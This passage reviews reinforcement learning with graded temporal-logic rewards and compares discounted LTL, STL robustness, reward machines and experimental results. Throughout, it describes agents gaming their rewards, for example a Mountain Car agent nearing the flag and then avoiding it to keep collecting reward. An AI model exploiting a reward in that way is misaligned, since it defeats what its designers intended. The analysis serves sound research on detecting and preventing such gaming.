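Alur and colleagues calculate the step k at which the two terms balance, where λᵏ = 1 − λᵏ = ½. This gives k = log 0.5 / log λ, which is about 69 for λ = 0.99. The balance point matters most when the robot can deliver only by running flat, so that p becomes true and q false at the same step. Delivering at step 1 would score 0.01, because the battery would have lasted only one step. Waiting raises the score until step 69, where it is just under 0.50. The robot therefore holds on to the parcel for 69 steps before making a delivery that it could have made at once. If it can also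 deliver without running flat, but only after 70 steps or more, it still scores higher by running flat at step 69.

### A contradiction that scores one half

Because of the same balance, a trace can get a positive score on a formula that no trace can satisfy, such as G p ∧ F ¬p. Alur and colleagues use this formula to show how much memory an agent may need. An agent that keeps p true forever scores 0. One that makes p false at step 69 scores just under 0.50, which is more than the robot scored when it satisfied its whole specification with a delivery at step 100.

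An engineer could accidentally write such a contradiction by putting its two halves in different clauses of a long specification. The training scores would rise and then level off, as they do for a difficult but possible task. The automaton of Almagor and colleagues can decide whether any trace scores above a given threshold, but the contradiction passes that test when the threshold is 0.4. Checking whether any trace satisfies the undiscounted formula would reveal the mistake.

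### Multiplying the scores

Geometric LTL multiplies the two terms, because the deadlines of F and G expire independently. With an expiry probability of 0.01 for both, it ranks the first two robots correctly:

| Trace | Boolean LTL | Discounted LTL | Geometric LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| p at step 100, q never fails | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| p at step 60, q fails at step 69 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| p at step 10, q fails at step 200 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

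The product lowers the second robot's score for both the wait and the flat battery. To score higher than the satisfying trace, a robot that delivers at step 60 would have to keep its charge until about step 110, compared with step 46 under the minimum.

The third trace still scores much higher than the satisfying one. A flat battery at step 200 counts as a failure only if G has not expired by then, which has a probability of about 0.13. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* points out that policies trained on these scores tend to satisfy formulas quickly, before the operators expire. In this example, that favours a quick delivery even if it leaves the battery flat later.

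The contradiction G p ∧ F ¬p also has a positive score. Its best score is about ¼ if the agent can't see the deadlines and almost ½ if it can, as with the robot that had to both stay at home and go away.

### Giving up probability for speed

Discounting can also rank a policy that sometimes violates the formula above one that always satisfies it, even for a formula as simple as F goal. Suppose one route to the goal takes 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, while another takes 30 steps and always succeeds. With λ = 0.99, the short route has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.86 and the long one 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74. The agent therefore takes the short route and fails in one run out of ten.

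A failed run scores 0 here, so no violating trace outranks a satisfying one. The short route has the higher expected score because its successful runs score so much higher. A route that is d steps shorter than one certain to succeed has the higher expected score if its success probability exceeds λᵈ. For d = 25 and λ = 0.99, this threshold is 0.78, so the agent would accept a failure rate of up to 22% to save 25 steps.

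Jackermeier and Abate note that for F a, their training objective corresponds exactly to the discounted LTL value, so it also favours the short route. They expect policies trained this way to keep a high probability of satisfaction in general, but that depends on how much time a risk can save. If the certain route took 100 steps longer than the risky one, the risky route would score higher even with a success probability of 0.4.

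This problem remains even when the score separates satisfying from violating traces. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) uses robustness, which is positive when a run satisfies the specification and at most 0 when it doesn't. Its specifications combine signal temporal logic formulas into a tree of subtasks, which the agent may have to complete in sequence, in parallel or as alternatives. The agent's reward at each step depends mainly on the change in robustness, so the total reward reflects the final robustness minus penalties for unsafe steps.

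They prove that if the environment is deterministic and a run with a positive net score is possible from almost every starting state, every policy with the highest expected reward satisfies the specification with probability 1. In a random environment, they prove only that the satisfaction probability is at least the expected net score divided by the highest possible one. Suppose the highest possible score is 1. A policy that reaches it 90% of the time and otherwise fails narrowly has an expected score of about 0.9. A policy that always succeeds with a score of 0.5 ranks lower, and the bound guarantees it a success probability of only 0.5.

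### A discount factor closer to 1

The next table shows how several changes affect the first two robots and the two routes. The last two rows use a combined formula explained below.

| Score | Satisfying robot | Violating robot | Short, risky route | Long, certain route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| λ = 0.99 and the undiscounted formula | 0.37 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
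| λ = 0.99 in two bands, w = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| λ = 0.99 in two bands, w = 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Raising λ to 0.999 corrects both rankings. But changing λ only rescales the time axis, as Alur and colleagues observe about their contradictory formula. The balancing point moves from step 69 to step 693, so a robot that delivers at step 600 and runs flat at step 693 scores 0.50, while one that delivers at step 1,000 and never runs flat scores 0.37.

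The certain route scores higher than the short one for any factor above about 0.9958. If the short route succeeded 99% of the time, the factor would have to exceed 0.9996. A specifier who doesn't know the risks and distances can't tell which factor is high enough. A higher factor also weakens the incentive to be quick and lengthens the horizon a learning algorithm needs. At a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon grows from 459 steps for λ = 0.99 to 4,603 for λ = 0.999.

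One can also raise only the factor on "always". With F_0.99 p ∧ G_0.999 q, the violating robot scores 0.07 and the satisfying one still scores 0.37, so the incentive to deliver quickly remains. A violating robot would now have to keep its charge until step 456 to outscore the satisfying one. Alur and colleagues' learning guarantee allows different factors in one formula, but their reward machine doesn't.

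When the reward comes from visits to an automaton's accepting states, a higher discount factor can favor an action that risks violating the formula. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* gives an example with two actions, which Jackermeier and Abate repeat with specific numbers. One action always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. The other leads with probability 0.99 to a loop that visits one at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a discount factor γ, the expected reward is 1/(1 − γ²) for the safe action and 0.99/(1 − γ) for the risky one, so the risky action scores higher for every γ above about 0.01. Even if it succeeded only 60% of the time, it would score higher for every γ above ⅔.

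Discounted LTL avoids this mistake. If the task is G_λ F_λ accepting, both loops score λ, because the longest wait in each is one step. The certain action therefore scores λ and the gamble scores 0.99λ. Counting visits favors the faster loop, even though both loops make infinitely many visits and so satisfy the formula equally well.

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* addresses this problem by discounting only at visits to accepting states. The resulting policy's satisfaction probability is at most 2 log(1/γ) × O below the highest possible, where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits in runs that fail. For O = 1, the loss is at most about 0.02 with γ = 0.99 and 0.002 with γ = 0.999. For F goal, a failed run never visits an accepting state, so O = 0 and no probability is lost, but the agent has no incentive to reach the goal quickly.

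### Adding the undiscounted formula

In the logic of Almagor and colleagues, a specifier can also write

F_0.99 p ∧ G_0.99 q ∧ F p ∧ G q.

Taking the minimum gives every violating trace a score of 0 and leaves the scores of satisfying traces unchanged. The shorter formula F_0.99 p ∧ G q gives the same scores. Threshold checking is still possible with the usual amount of computation, but the ordinary "always" makes learning difficult again, as it does for G safe. The addition also does not help with the two routes, because a run that never reaches the goal already scores 0.

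If q has to hold only until p does, the specifier can write q U_λ p instead. A trace on which q fails before p holds scores 0, and any other trace scores λⁿ, so a violating trace never scores higher than a satisfying one. The formula remains learnable because every operator has a discount. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a score of this kind for reaching a safe base, with a single reward at the first safe arrival that is larger when the arrival is earlier. For a given policy, the discounted value is positive in the same states as the undiscounted one, so a state with any chance of success still has a positive value. Discounting may still favour a faster policy that is less likely to succeed. For the parcel robot, "until" would change the task, because the battery could run flat after the delivery without any penalty.

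Another option keeps the scores of violating traces but moves them below those of all satisfying traces. Let φ be the discounted formula, ψ the ordinary one and w a weight of at most ½. The formula

(ψ ∧ ¬∇_w ¬φ) ∨ ∇_w φ

gives a satisfying trace the value 1 − w + w·V(φ) and a violating trace w·V(φ). With w = ½, satisfying traces for the robot's task score above ½ and violating ones below it. An average of φ and ψ would do the same, but averaging makes model checking undecidable, while the scaling operator ∇ doesn't. The learning difficulty remains, because ψ has no discount.

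Even so, the risky route scores slightly higher at w = ½. The certain route scores higher only if w is below about 0.46, so the specifier must choose how much speed counts relative to success. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) leaves a similar choice to the user. It treats an LTL formula as a constraint alongside an ordinary reward, with an adjustable weight on satisfying the formula. It uses a weight because there may be no policy that reaches the highest satisfaction probability, only policies that come ever closer to it. In the experiments, the trade-off became less severe once the weight was high enough for the agent to learn to satisfy the formula.

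### A minimum that holds with probability 1

Almagor and Kupferman address the risk directly. The user sets a minimum t, and their method finds the controller with the highest expected score among those that score at least t with probability 1. It extends their MDP construction for LTL[F]:

1. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces with a score of at least t.
2. Find the states from which some controller can make the automaton accept with probability 1. If the starting state isn't one of them, no controller meets the minimum, and the user can try a lower one.
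3. Remove every action that could lead out of these states for some input.
4. Find the controller with the highest expected score in what remains.

This method finds the best expected score under such a minimum, whereas earlier methods could only decide whether a controller reaches a given score. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete with or without the minimum.

Setting the minimum on the graded formula would not have helped with the two robots, because a minimum of 0.4 would rule out the satisfying robot and admit the violating one. But Almagor and Kupferman let the user set the minimum on one formula and maximise the expected score of another. If F goal is the hard constraint and speed is the score to maximise, only the route that is certain to reach the goal remains. Because LTL[F] has no discounting, the user would have to write out the value of each delay up to some limit.

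The guarantee lowers the expected score, in this case from 0.86 to 0.74. The size of the drop depends partly on the information available to the controller. In the example with four messages and a channel that is noisy 10% of the time, guaranteeing a score of ¾ lowers the expected score from 0.9 to 0.75. If the noise can change only after every second message, the controller can always encode the first and third messages and encode the other two only if it has just observed noise. This still guarantees ¾ and gives an expected score of about 0.86.

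A requirement of probability 1 rules out even small risks. If the long route failed once in a million runs, neither route would meet the constraint, and the method would return no controller. Lowering t would not help, because F goal has only the values 0 and 1. The method also needs a model of the environment, because an agent that is still learning can't distinguish a route that never fails from one that hasn't failed yet.

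### When no policy can succeed

Alur and colleagues defend partial credit for cases in which full satisfaction is impossible. For example, suppose a machine must never break down, but its probability of breaking down at each step is 0.001 under one maintenance plan and 0.01 under another. Both plans satisfy G working with probability 0, so Boolean LTL ranks them equally. With λ = 0.99, G_λ working gives them expected scores of 0.91 and 0.50.

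Adding the undiscounted formula would give both plans a score of 0, and requiring G working to hold with probability 1 would rule out both. The two-band formula with w = ½ preserves the preference, with scores of 0.45 and 0.25. The defence therefore supports ranking violating traces against each other, but not ranking a violating trace above a satisfying one. The latter happened with the parcel robot, which could have completed its task.

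One could rank policies by satisfaction probability first and use the discounted score only to break ties, as Voloshin and colleagues do with costs. The two maintenance plans tie at probability 0, so the discounted score decides between them, while the certain route to the goal wins on probability alone. But this order puts any difference in probability ahead of any delay. A route that takes a million steps and always succeeds would beat a five-step route that fails once in a million runs, which few specifiers would want.

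## What happened when agents were trained on graded scores?

An agent that finds the best policy will do whatever scores highest, even if that is a risky shortcut. But agents in training have limited experience and may never find that policy. Graded scores are attractive for training mainly because they give early feedback. A graded reward can rise as the agent gets closer to the goal, while a reward given only for fully satisfying the formula can stay at 0 for thousands of episodes.

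### Propositions with degrees

Omar Adalat and Francesco Belardinelli trained agents on graded formulas in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. Their finite-trace version of LTL[F] has no weighted averages, only the minimum, the maximum and 1 − x. The grading comes from the propositions themselves, which take values between 0 and 1. For a cart that has to balance a pole, the value of *balanced* is

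1 − |angle| / 0.209,

or 0 if the pole tilts by more than 0.209 radians (12 degrees). A tilt of 6 degrees is therefore worth about 0.5.

Each formula is turned into a monitor, a finite-state machine with registers that store numbers. After every action, the monitor reads the new state, updates its registers and outputs a reward, which is the formula's value on the trace so far multiplied by a weight. For F p, a register stores the highest value of p so far, and for G p the lowest. F G p and G F p need only the current value of p, because on a finite trace both formulas equal p's value at the last position. The monitor's size grows only linearly with the formula's size. An agent usually has several formulas, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards from their monitors. The cart, for example, gets F G reach_goal with a weight of 2 and G balanced with a weight of 4.

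Formulas without "until" or "eventually" count as safety formulas. Once the agent violates one, the monitor gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, at every later step, regardless of the other formulas. If that reward is zero, a robot that lets its battery run flat gets nothing afterwards but keeps its earlier rewards. Many of the specifications also include a time penalty of 1 point per step, so with a fixed reward of zero, an agent that is unlikely to reach the goal can avoid further penalties by breaking the safety rule.

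### Twelve environments

In each of 12 environments, Adalat and Belardinelli compared a hand-written reward (the "base" reward) with rewards from a Boolean monitor and a graded monitor. In the six physics simulations, the agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a neural-network policy through small updates. Each reward had ten training runs of 500,000 steps, or a million steps for Pendulum. In the six grid worlds, the agents used Q-learning with a table of values, in 500 runs of 2,000 episodes.

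Rewards on different scales can't be compared directly, so the paper defines a measure of task completion between 0 and 1 for each environment. The agent never sees this measure. The experimenters compute it at the last step of each episode, and the table gives its average over all training episodes as a percentage.

| Environment and task | Base | Boolean | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot: swing a two-link arm up to a target height | 99.07 | 4.84 | 94.77 |
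| Cartpole: balance a pole and move the cart to a goal | 44.67 | 30.92 | 33.34 |
| Mountain Car: get an underpowered car up a hill | 39.82 | 37.04 | 42.28 |
| Pendulum: swing a pendulum up and hold it there | 74.39 | 45.03 | 72.11 |
| Bipedal Walker: walk upright at a steady speed | 16.78 | 7.43 | 14.43 |
| Lunar Lander: land softly on a pad | 57.45 | 43.44 | 45.61 |
| Frozen Lake: cross a grid with holes | 58.86 | 62.16 | 58.96 |
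| Cliff Walking: reach a goal without falling off a cliff | 85.33 | 84.38 | 84.95 |
| Taxi: pick up a passenger and drop them off | 71.19 | 46.50 | 52.76 |
| Island Navigation: reach a goal without entering water | 96.81 | 76.37 | 76.72 |
| Conveyor Belt: rescue a vase before it falls | 60.96 | 27.10 | 28.70 |
| Sokoban: reach a goal without trapping a box | 50.23 | 52.00 | 53.15 |

The graded monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments. It clearly beat the base reward in only two, Mountain Car and Sokoban. The averages cover all of training, so they reflect how fast the agents learned as well as how good their final policies were.

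Frozen Lake is an exception to the paper's claim that a graded monitor should always do at least as well as a Boolean one. The graded monitor did 3.2 points worse there, and the 95% confidence intervals are only ±0.1. Grading can't have caused this gap, because both monitors used the same formulas with true-or-false propositions, so something else in the two implementations must differ. In six of the other environments, the graded monitor's lead is smaller than this unexplained gap, so those leads are weak evidence that grading helped.

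### The two largest gains

The graded monitor's biggest leads were in Acrobot and Pendulum, and in both cases the two monitors differed in more than grading.

In Acrobot, the graded specification gave reaching the target height a weight of 50 instead of 10 and added a term for upward speed. The Boolean monitor gave −1 per step and a bonus of 10 at the target height. Acrobot's standard reward is almost the same, with −1 per step until the arm reaches the height and no bonus. Yet agents averaged 99.07% with the standard reward and 4.84% with the Boolean monitor. Rare feedback can't fully explain the gap, since feedback is just as rare under the standard reward. The Boolean monitor's rewards even passed the paper's convergence test after 600 episodes, so stable rewards are weak evidence of success.

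In Pendulum, the Boolean propositions require exact equality. *Upright* is true only if the cosine of the angle is exactly 1, and *stabilised* only if the angular velocity is exactly 1 (presumably a misprint for 0). A simulated pendulum almost never meets either condition, so the Boolean monitor gives a reward of −1 at nearly every step, whatever the agent does. A fairer comparison would have accepted angles within a few degrees of upright. The Boolean average of 45% doesn't indicate even partial success, because a pendulum that hangs motionless scores 50%, the average of 0 for uprightness and 1 for stability.

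Sokoban better illustrates what grading can add. Pushing the box into a corner is irreversible, while pushing it against a single wall still leaves some ways to move it. The graded proposition penalizes the corner by 1 and the wall by ½, but the Boolean one treats them alike. The graded monitor scored highest of the three, but beat the Boolean monitor by only about one point.

### What the hidden measure can detect

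The idea of a hidden measure comes from DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, the source of three of the 12 environments. There, the measure can reveal when an agent earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend, but only if it depends on something other than the quantities that determine the reward.

In several of these experiments, task completion is calculated from the same graded propositions that the monitor rewards. In Cartpole, it is the average of *reach_goal* and *balanced*. Pendulum and Bipedal Walker use the same kind of average, and Mountain Car uses *reach_goal* alone. If an agent found a way to raise these values without doing what the designer wanted, its task completion would rise too.

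An agent can also get a substantial score on this measure without getting closer to the goal. A cart that keeps its pole perfectly upright but never moves towards the goal scores 50%, more than the average for any of the three rewards. In Mountain Car, the value of *reach_goal* rises from 0 at position −1.2 to 1 at the flag, at position 0.5. The car starts near −0.5, where it already scores 41%. So the graded monitor's average of 42.28%, the best of the three, doesn't show that its cars usually reached the flag.

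Adalat and Belardinelli note that grading by Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal, caused problems in the grid worlds because it ignores obstacles and draws agents into unproductive areas. In Cliff Walking, the tiles next to the cliff had some of the highest rewards. They went back to true-or-false propositions in Cliff Walking, Frozen Lake and Island Navigation. This is the clearest sign in the paper that a graded proposition can be a poor proxy, but the paper reports no results for the abandoned distance-based version.

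Other definitions would cause problems if the code follows them as printed:

- In Cartpole, *reach_goal* is the cart's position divided by the goal position of 2, without an upper limit. A cart at 2.3 would score 1.15, so overshooting would earn more than stopping at the goal.
- In Bipedal Walker, the proposition for steady speed has the value 0 when the robot stands still. "Always" keeps the lowest value, so a robot that starts from rest would get 0 for the whole episode. The safety rule would then block its other rewards as well.
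- In Frozen Lake, the formula for staying out of the holes has a weight of −10, which would penalise agents for staying out.

The reported results suggest that the code differs from at least some of these definitions. Still, such mistakes are easy to make, and a training curve may not reveal them.

### Payment at every step

Even with a perfect proposition, giving the current value as reward at every step changes the objective. Suppose the formula is F G reach_goal and an episode has ten steps. One agent holds a value of 0.6 throughout, and another has 0 until it reaches 1.0 at step 6 and then stays there. The formula's final value is 0.6 for the first agent and 1.0 for the second. But the first agent's total reward is 6 (ten steps at 0.6), while the second's is 5 (five steps at 1.0). Maximising total reward therefore favours the agent that never reaches the goal.

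A longer episode reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 500 steps, the second agent gets more reward if it arrives by step 200. Both learning algorithms also discount rewards, which makes early rewards count for even more.

The conflict is sharper when success ends the episode, as it does in Mountain Car. At each step, the graded specification there gives a reward of 50 times the best value of *reach_goal* so far, plus up to 25 for speed, with no time penalty. Suppose a car has reached position 0.4, where the value is 0.94, and 100 steps remain. If it drives on to the flag, it gets the position reward of 50 once and the episode ends. If it stays away from the flag, it gets 47 at each of the 100 steps, or about 3,000 in total after applying the experiments' discount factor of 0.99. The best policy under this reward is therefore to come close to the flag and then avoid it until time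 runs out.

The Boolean monitor doesn't reward waiting, since it gives no reward for F reach_goal until the car reaches the flag. Graded scores give an agent feedback that helps it get near the goal, but in this design they also give it a reason not to finish. The published averages don't show whether any agent learned to wait.

One remedy is to reward the agent for the change in value at each step, not the value itself. The first agent in the ten-step example would then receive 0.6 in total and the second 1.0, matching the final values. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's rewards largely work this way, and the reward machine of Alur and colleagues is designed so that its discounted rewards add up exactly to the formula's value. Another remedy is to give a single reward at the end. In *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, Curry and Speranzon (2026) trained an agent in a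 small grid game that gives a graded score, scaled to between −1 and 1, at the end of each 195-step episode. This removes the mismatch, but the agent gets no feedback during the episode.

### How robustness scores a signal

The score in that game is the robustness of a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), whose temporal operators have time windows. F_[0,4] p means that p holds at some time in the next 4 seconds, and G_[0,4] p means that p holds throughout that time.

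*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) gives the usual rules for computing robustness. A condition such as x ≥ 8 has robustness x − 8, and "not" reverses the sign. As in LTL[F], "and" and "always" take the minimum and "eventually" takes the maximum, with "always" and "eventually" each evaluated over a time window.

Suppose a robot has to stay at least 1 metre from an obstacle and reach position 8 within 4 seconds:

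G_[0,4](d ≥ 1) ∧ F_[0,4](x ≥ 8).

The table gives the distance d and position x of three runs, measured once per second.

| Run | d at seconds 0 to 4 | x at seconds 0 to 4 | "Always" | "Eventually" | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 1.2, 3, 5 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 7.9 | 4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

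Run A comes close to the obstacle once and reaches the target easily. Run B stays close to the obstacle throughout and barely reaches the target. Both have a robustness of 0.2 because the minimum depends only on the worst part of each run. The agent can raise run A's score only by increasing its distance from the obstacle at second 2.

The units also matter. If the engineer measured d and its limit in centimetres, the "always" part of run A would be worth 20 instead of 0.2, and the position would then determine the score. Adalat and Belardinelli avoid this by keeping every proposition's value between 0 and 1, although the designer still has to decide which distance counts as 0.

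### Subgoals with due times

Robustness alone can be a poor training signal. Meng and colleagues tested it on ten STL tasks involving a point moving in a plane. Agents that saw the time and their progress but were rewarded only for robustness satisfied the formula in 11.73% of tests. A score for the full trajectory comes late and doesn't show which action to change.

The TGPO method gives the agent rewards during an episode as well as a robustness score at the end. The formula F_[0,160] A ∧ F_[0,160] B requires a robot to visit A and B within 160 steps, but doesn't specify when or in which order. TGPO proposes specific times, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120, which give the agent a sequence of subgoals with due times. The agent's reward at each step depends on its distance from the current subgoal. It also gets 20 points for each completed subgoal and another 20 for completing them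 all without entering a forbidden region, and it loses a few points for each violation. During training, TGPO learns to estimate which schedules are promising and tries those more often.

Adding these parts one after another shows which ones mattered on the same ten tasks:

| Reward | Formula satisfied |
|---|---|
| Robustness only | 11.73% |
| Robustness and penalty for violations | 46.85% |
| The same, with points for progress | 49.80% |
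| Robustness, penalty and distance | 84.59% |
| All parts | 88.99% |

The distance term made the largest difference. It is also a graded signal, but it tracks one subgoal at a time instead of scoring the whole run with a single number.

Meng and colleagues also tested TGPO on a wheeled robot, a robot arm, a simulated quadrotor and a four-legged "ant". TGPO satisfied the formula in 86.46% of tests with the quadrotor and 61.57% with the ant, while most of the other methods stayed below 10% on both. TGPO had only one attempt per starting position, whereas each of the other methods had ten and kept the one with the highest robustness.

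An agent passes the test only if its run satisfies the formula, so collecting distance rewards isn't enough. The results therefore show that shaping with distance rewards leads to satisfaction, at least for the formulas tested. Those formulas had no "or", no requirement to keep revisiting a place forever, and at most five due times.

### Remembering deadlines

A robustness reward also depends on the past. If a robot has to return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting a target, the value of its current position depends on when it made the visit. Standard learning algorithms assume that the current state contains everything relevant. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, add the missing memory with a reward machine that keeps a list of open obligations, each with its own clock. A visit to the target adds an entry to the list. If the robot doesn't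 return within 30 steps, it can never earn that entry's share of the reward. Bozkurt et al. prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

They aim to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula rather than expected robustness, because a policy with high average robustness can still violate the formula often, as with Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's rewards.

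The experiments used five simulated systems, from a cart-pole to a robotic hand. The agent had to move a coordinate x above 3 and later below −3, without ever leaving the range from −6 to 6. The harder version added the 30-step limit for returning to the centre. The highest possible robustness is 1.5, which an agent reaches by turning back at 4.5 and −4.5, halfway between the target's edge and the forbidden zone. Going further into the target would reduce the margin to the forbidden zone.

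On the easier task, agents with the reward machine soon satisfied the formula in every test. The competing agents received the robustness score as a reward at every step and had either a stack of past observations or a neural network with memory. They kept up on only one robot-arm task. Once the deadline was added, they did much worse, while the agents with the reward machine stayed at or near full satisfaction. The comparison doesn't show that memory caused the difference, because rewarding the competing agents at every step also changes what they maximise.

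In a second comparison, which bears more directly on grading, Bozkurt and colleagues ran two versions of their machine. In one, a state near a boundary counts as partly satisfying the condition, and in the other every condition is either true or false. Satisfaction rates were generally similar, but the graded version usually achieved larger margins. In these tasks, the agents needed the machine's memory to satisfy the formula, and grading mainly increased the margin by which they satisfied it.

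### Soft boundaries and tubes

Partial satisfaction near a boundary can also speed up learning. With true-or-false propositions, a small change to an action usually leaves every proposition unchanged, so the reward gives no direction for improvement. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) replace each true-or-false label with a probability that rises smoothly as the state crosses the boundary. They combine these soft labels with simulators that can calculate how each action affects later states, so the learning algorithm can compute directly how to adjust the policy. On difficult control tasks with physical contact, their agents achieved up to twice the returns of agents trained with true-or-false labels. They also prove a limit, which the designer can tighten, on how far the smooth reward can differ from the true-or-false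 one.

The same paper goes too far in stating that specifying tasks in LTL "inherently prevents mismatches between the intended behavior and the behavior learned". An agent that prevents all requests satisfies G(request → F grant), so a correct reward for that formula still accepts it. The guarantee only relates the reward to the formula, so the designer has to make sure that the formula matches the intention.

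In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) compute a "tube" before training. The tube is an allowed region for each moment in time, and every run that stays inside it satisfies the formula. At each step, one version of the reward adds up the agent's distances from the nearest wall in each dimension, with negative values outside the tube. The method uses no robustness score, and the agent needs no memory, only its current state and the time.

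The guarantee requires the agent to stay inside the tube at every step, but the reward is a sum, so large margins at some steps can offset an excursion at another. A run with a margin of 0.5 at nine steps and −1 at the tenth has a total reward of 3.5. A run with a margin of 0.3 at all ten steps has a total of only 3, even though it never leaves the tube. A large margin in one dimension, such as a cart's position, can also offset an excursion in another, such as its pole's angle.

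Jagabathula and colleagues tested the reward on a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft. The cart had to swing its pole up within 5 seconds, keep it within 15 degrees of vertical, and spend seconds 10 to 12 in one region and seconds 18 to 20 in another. It left the tube slightly between seconds 10 and 12 and then returned. The formula can be satisfied even if the cart leaves the tube, and the team reports that it was. The team presents this ability to recover as an advantage, because some controllers derived from equations fail altogether outside the tube. They also acknowledge that in a safety-critical setting even a brief exit could cause a collision, and that their method gives no hard guarantee against one.

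In the spacecraft test, the learned controller stayed within a torque limit of 700 newton-metres that an earlier tube-based controller exceeded. The paper shows individual runs but gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how often the agents left their tubes.

### High scores without the intended behaviour

None of these seven studies was designed to find agents that score highly without doing what the specifier wanted. Bacchiani's vacuity audit was designed to find a similar problem, but the agents it covered had no graded scores. The closest documented case is in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026).

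One method uses STL formulas to trigger the transitions of a reward machine, which helps when rewards are rare. In a grid where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the machine rewards progress in stages. On the largest grid, 12 by 12, agents with the machine needed 27 steps on average, compared with 926 for agents with only the standard reward. On a 7-by-7 grid, both groups did equally well.

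In a second task, a cart had to keep its pole upright, visit region A on the left, and then move to region B on the right and stay there. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 while in B. Some agents went to A and stayed on the left. They collected about 800 points, while agents that completed the task collected about 3,000.

These agents had settled for a local optimum created by the stage rewards. They weren't exploiting the score in the strict sense, because the intended behaviour earned almost four times as much. To do better, an agent had to give up a steady reward and risk dropping the pole on the way to a larger reward it might never have received. In Mountain Car, by contrast, an agent that avoids the flag would earn more than one that reaches it, so better learning would make avoiding the flag more likely.

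Gómez Ruiz and colleagues dealt with the stalled carts by adding a second reward machine, which ends the episode when this formula becomes true:

F_[100,200] G_[0,300](x < 0).

The rule describes a cart that stays on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. In all ten training runs with this rule, the agents eventually reached about 3,000 points. The rule covers only the pattern the designers had noticed, so a cart that briefly crossed the middle every 200 steps would never trigger it.

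Their third environment, a simulated highway, comes closer to an independent check. The reward machine reacts to short formulas, such as staying out of the right lane for 10 steps. After every 100,000 training steps, the researchers also test the agent on longer formulas that don't affect its reward, such as driving in the right lane for 15 steps in a row at some point. An agent that learned to avoid the short penalties without settling in the right lane would fail the longer test. But both sets of formulas involve only the agent's speed, its lane and the cars in front of it, so an agent that regularly forced the driver behind it to brake could pass them all.
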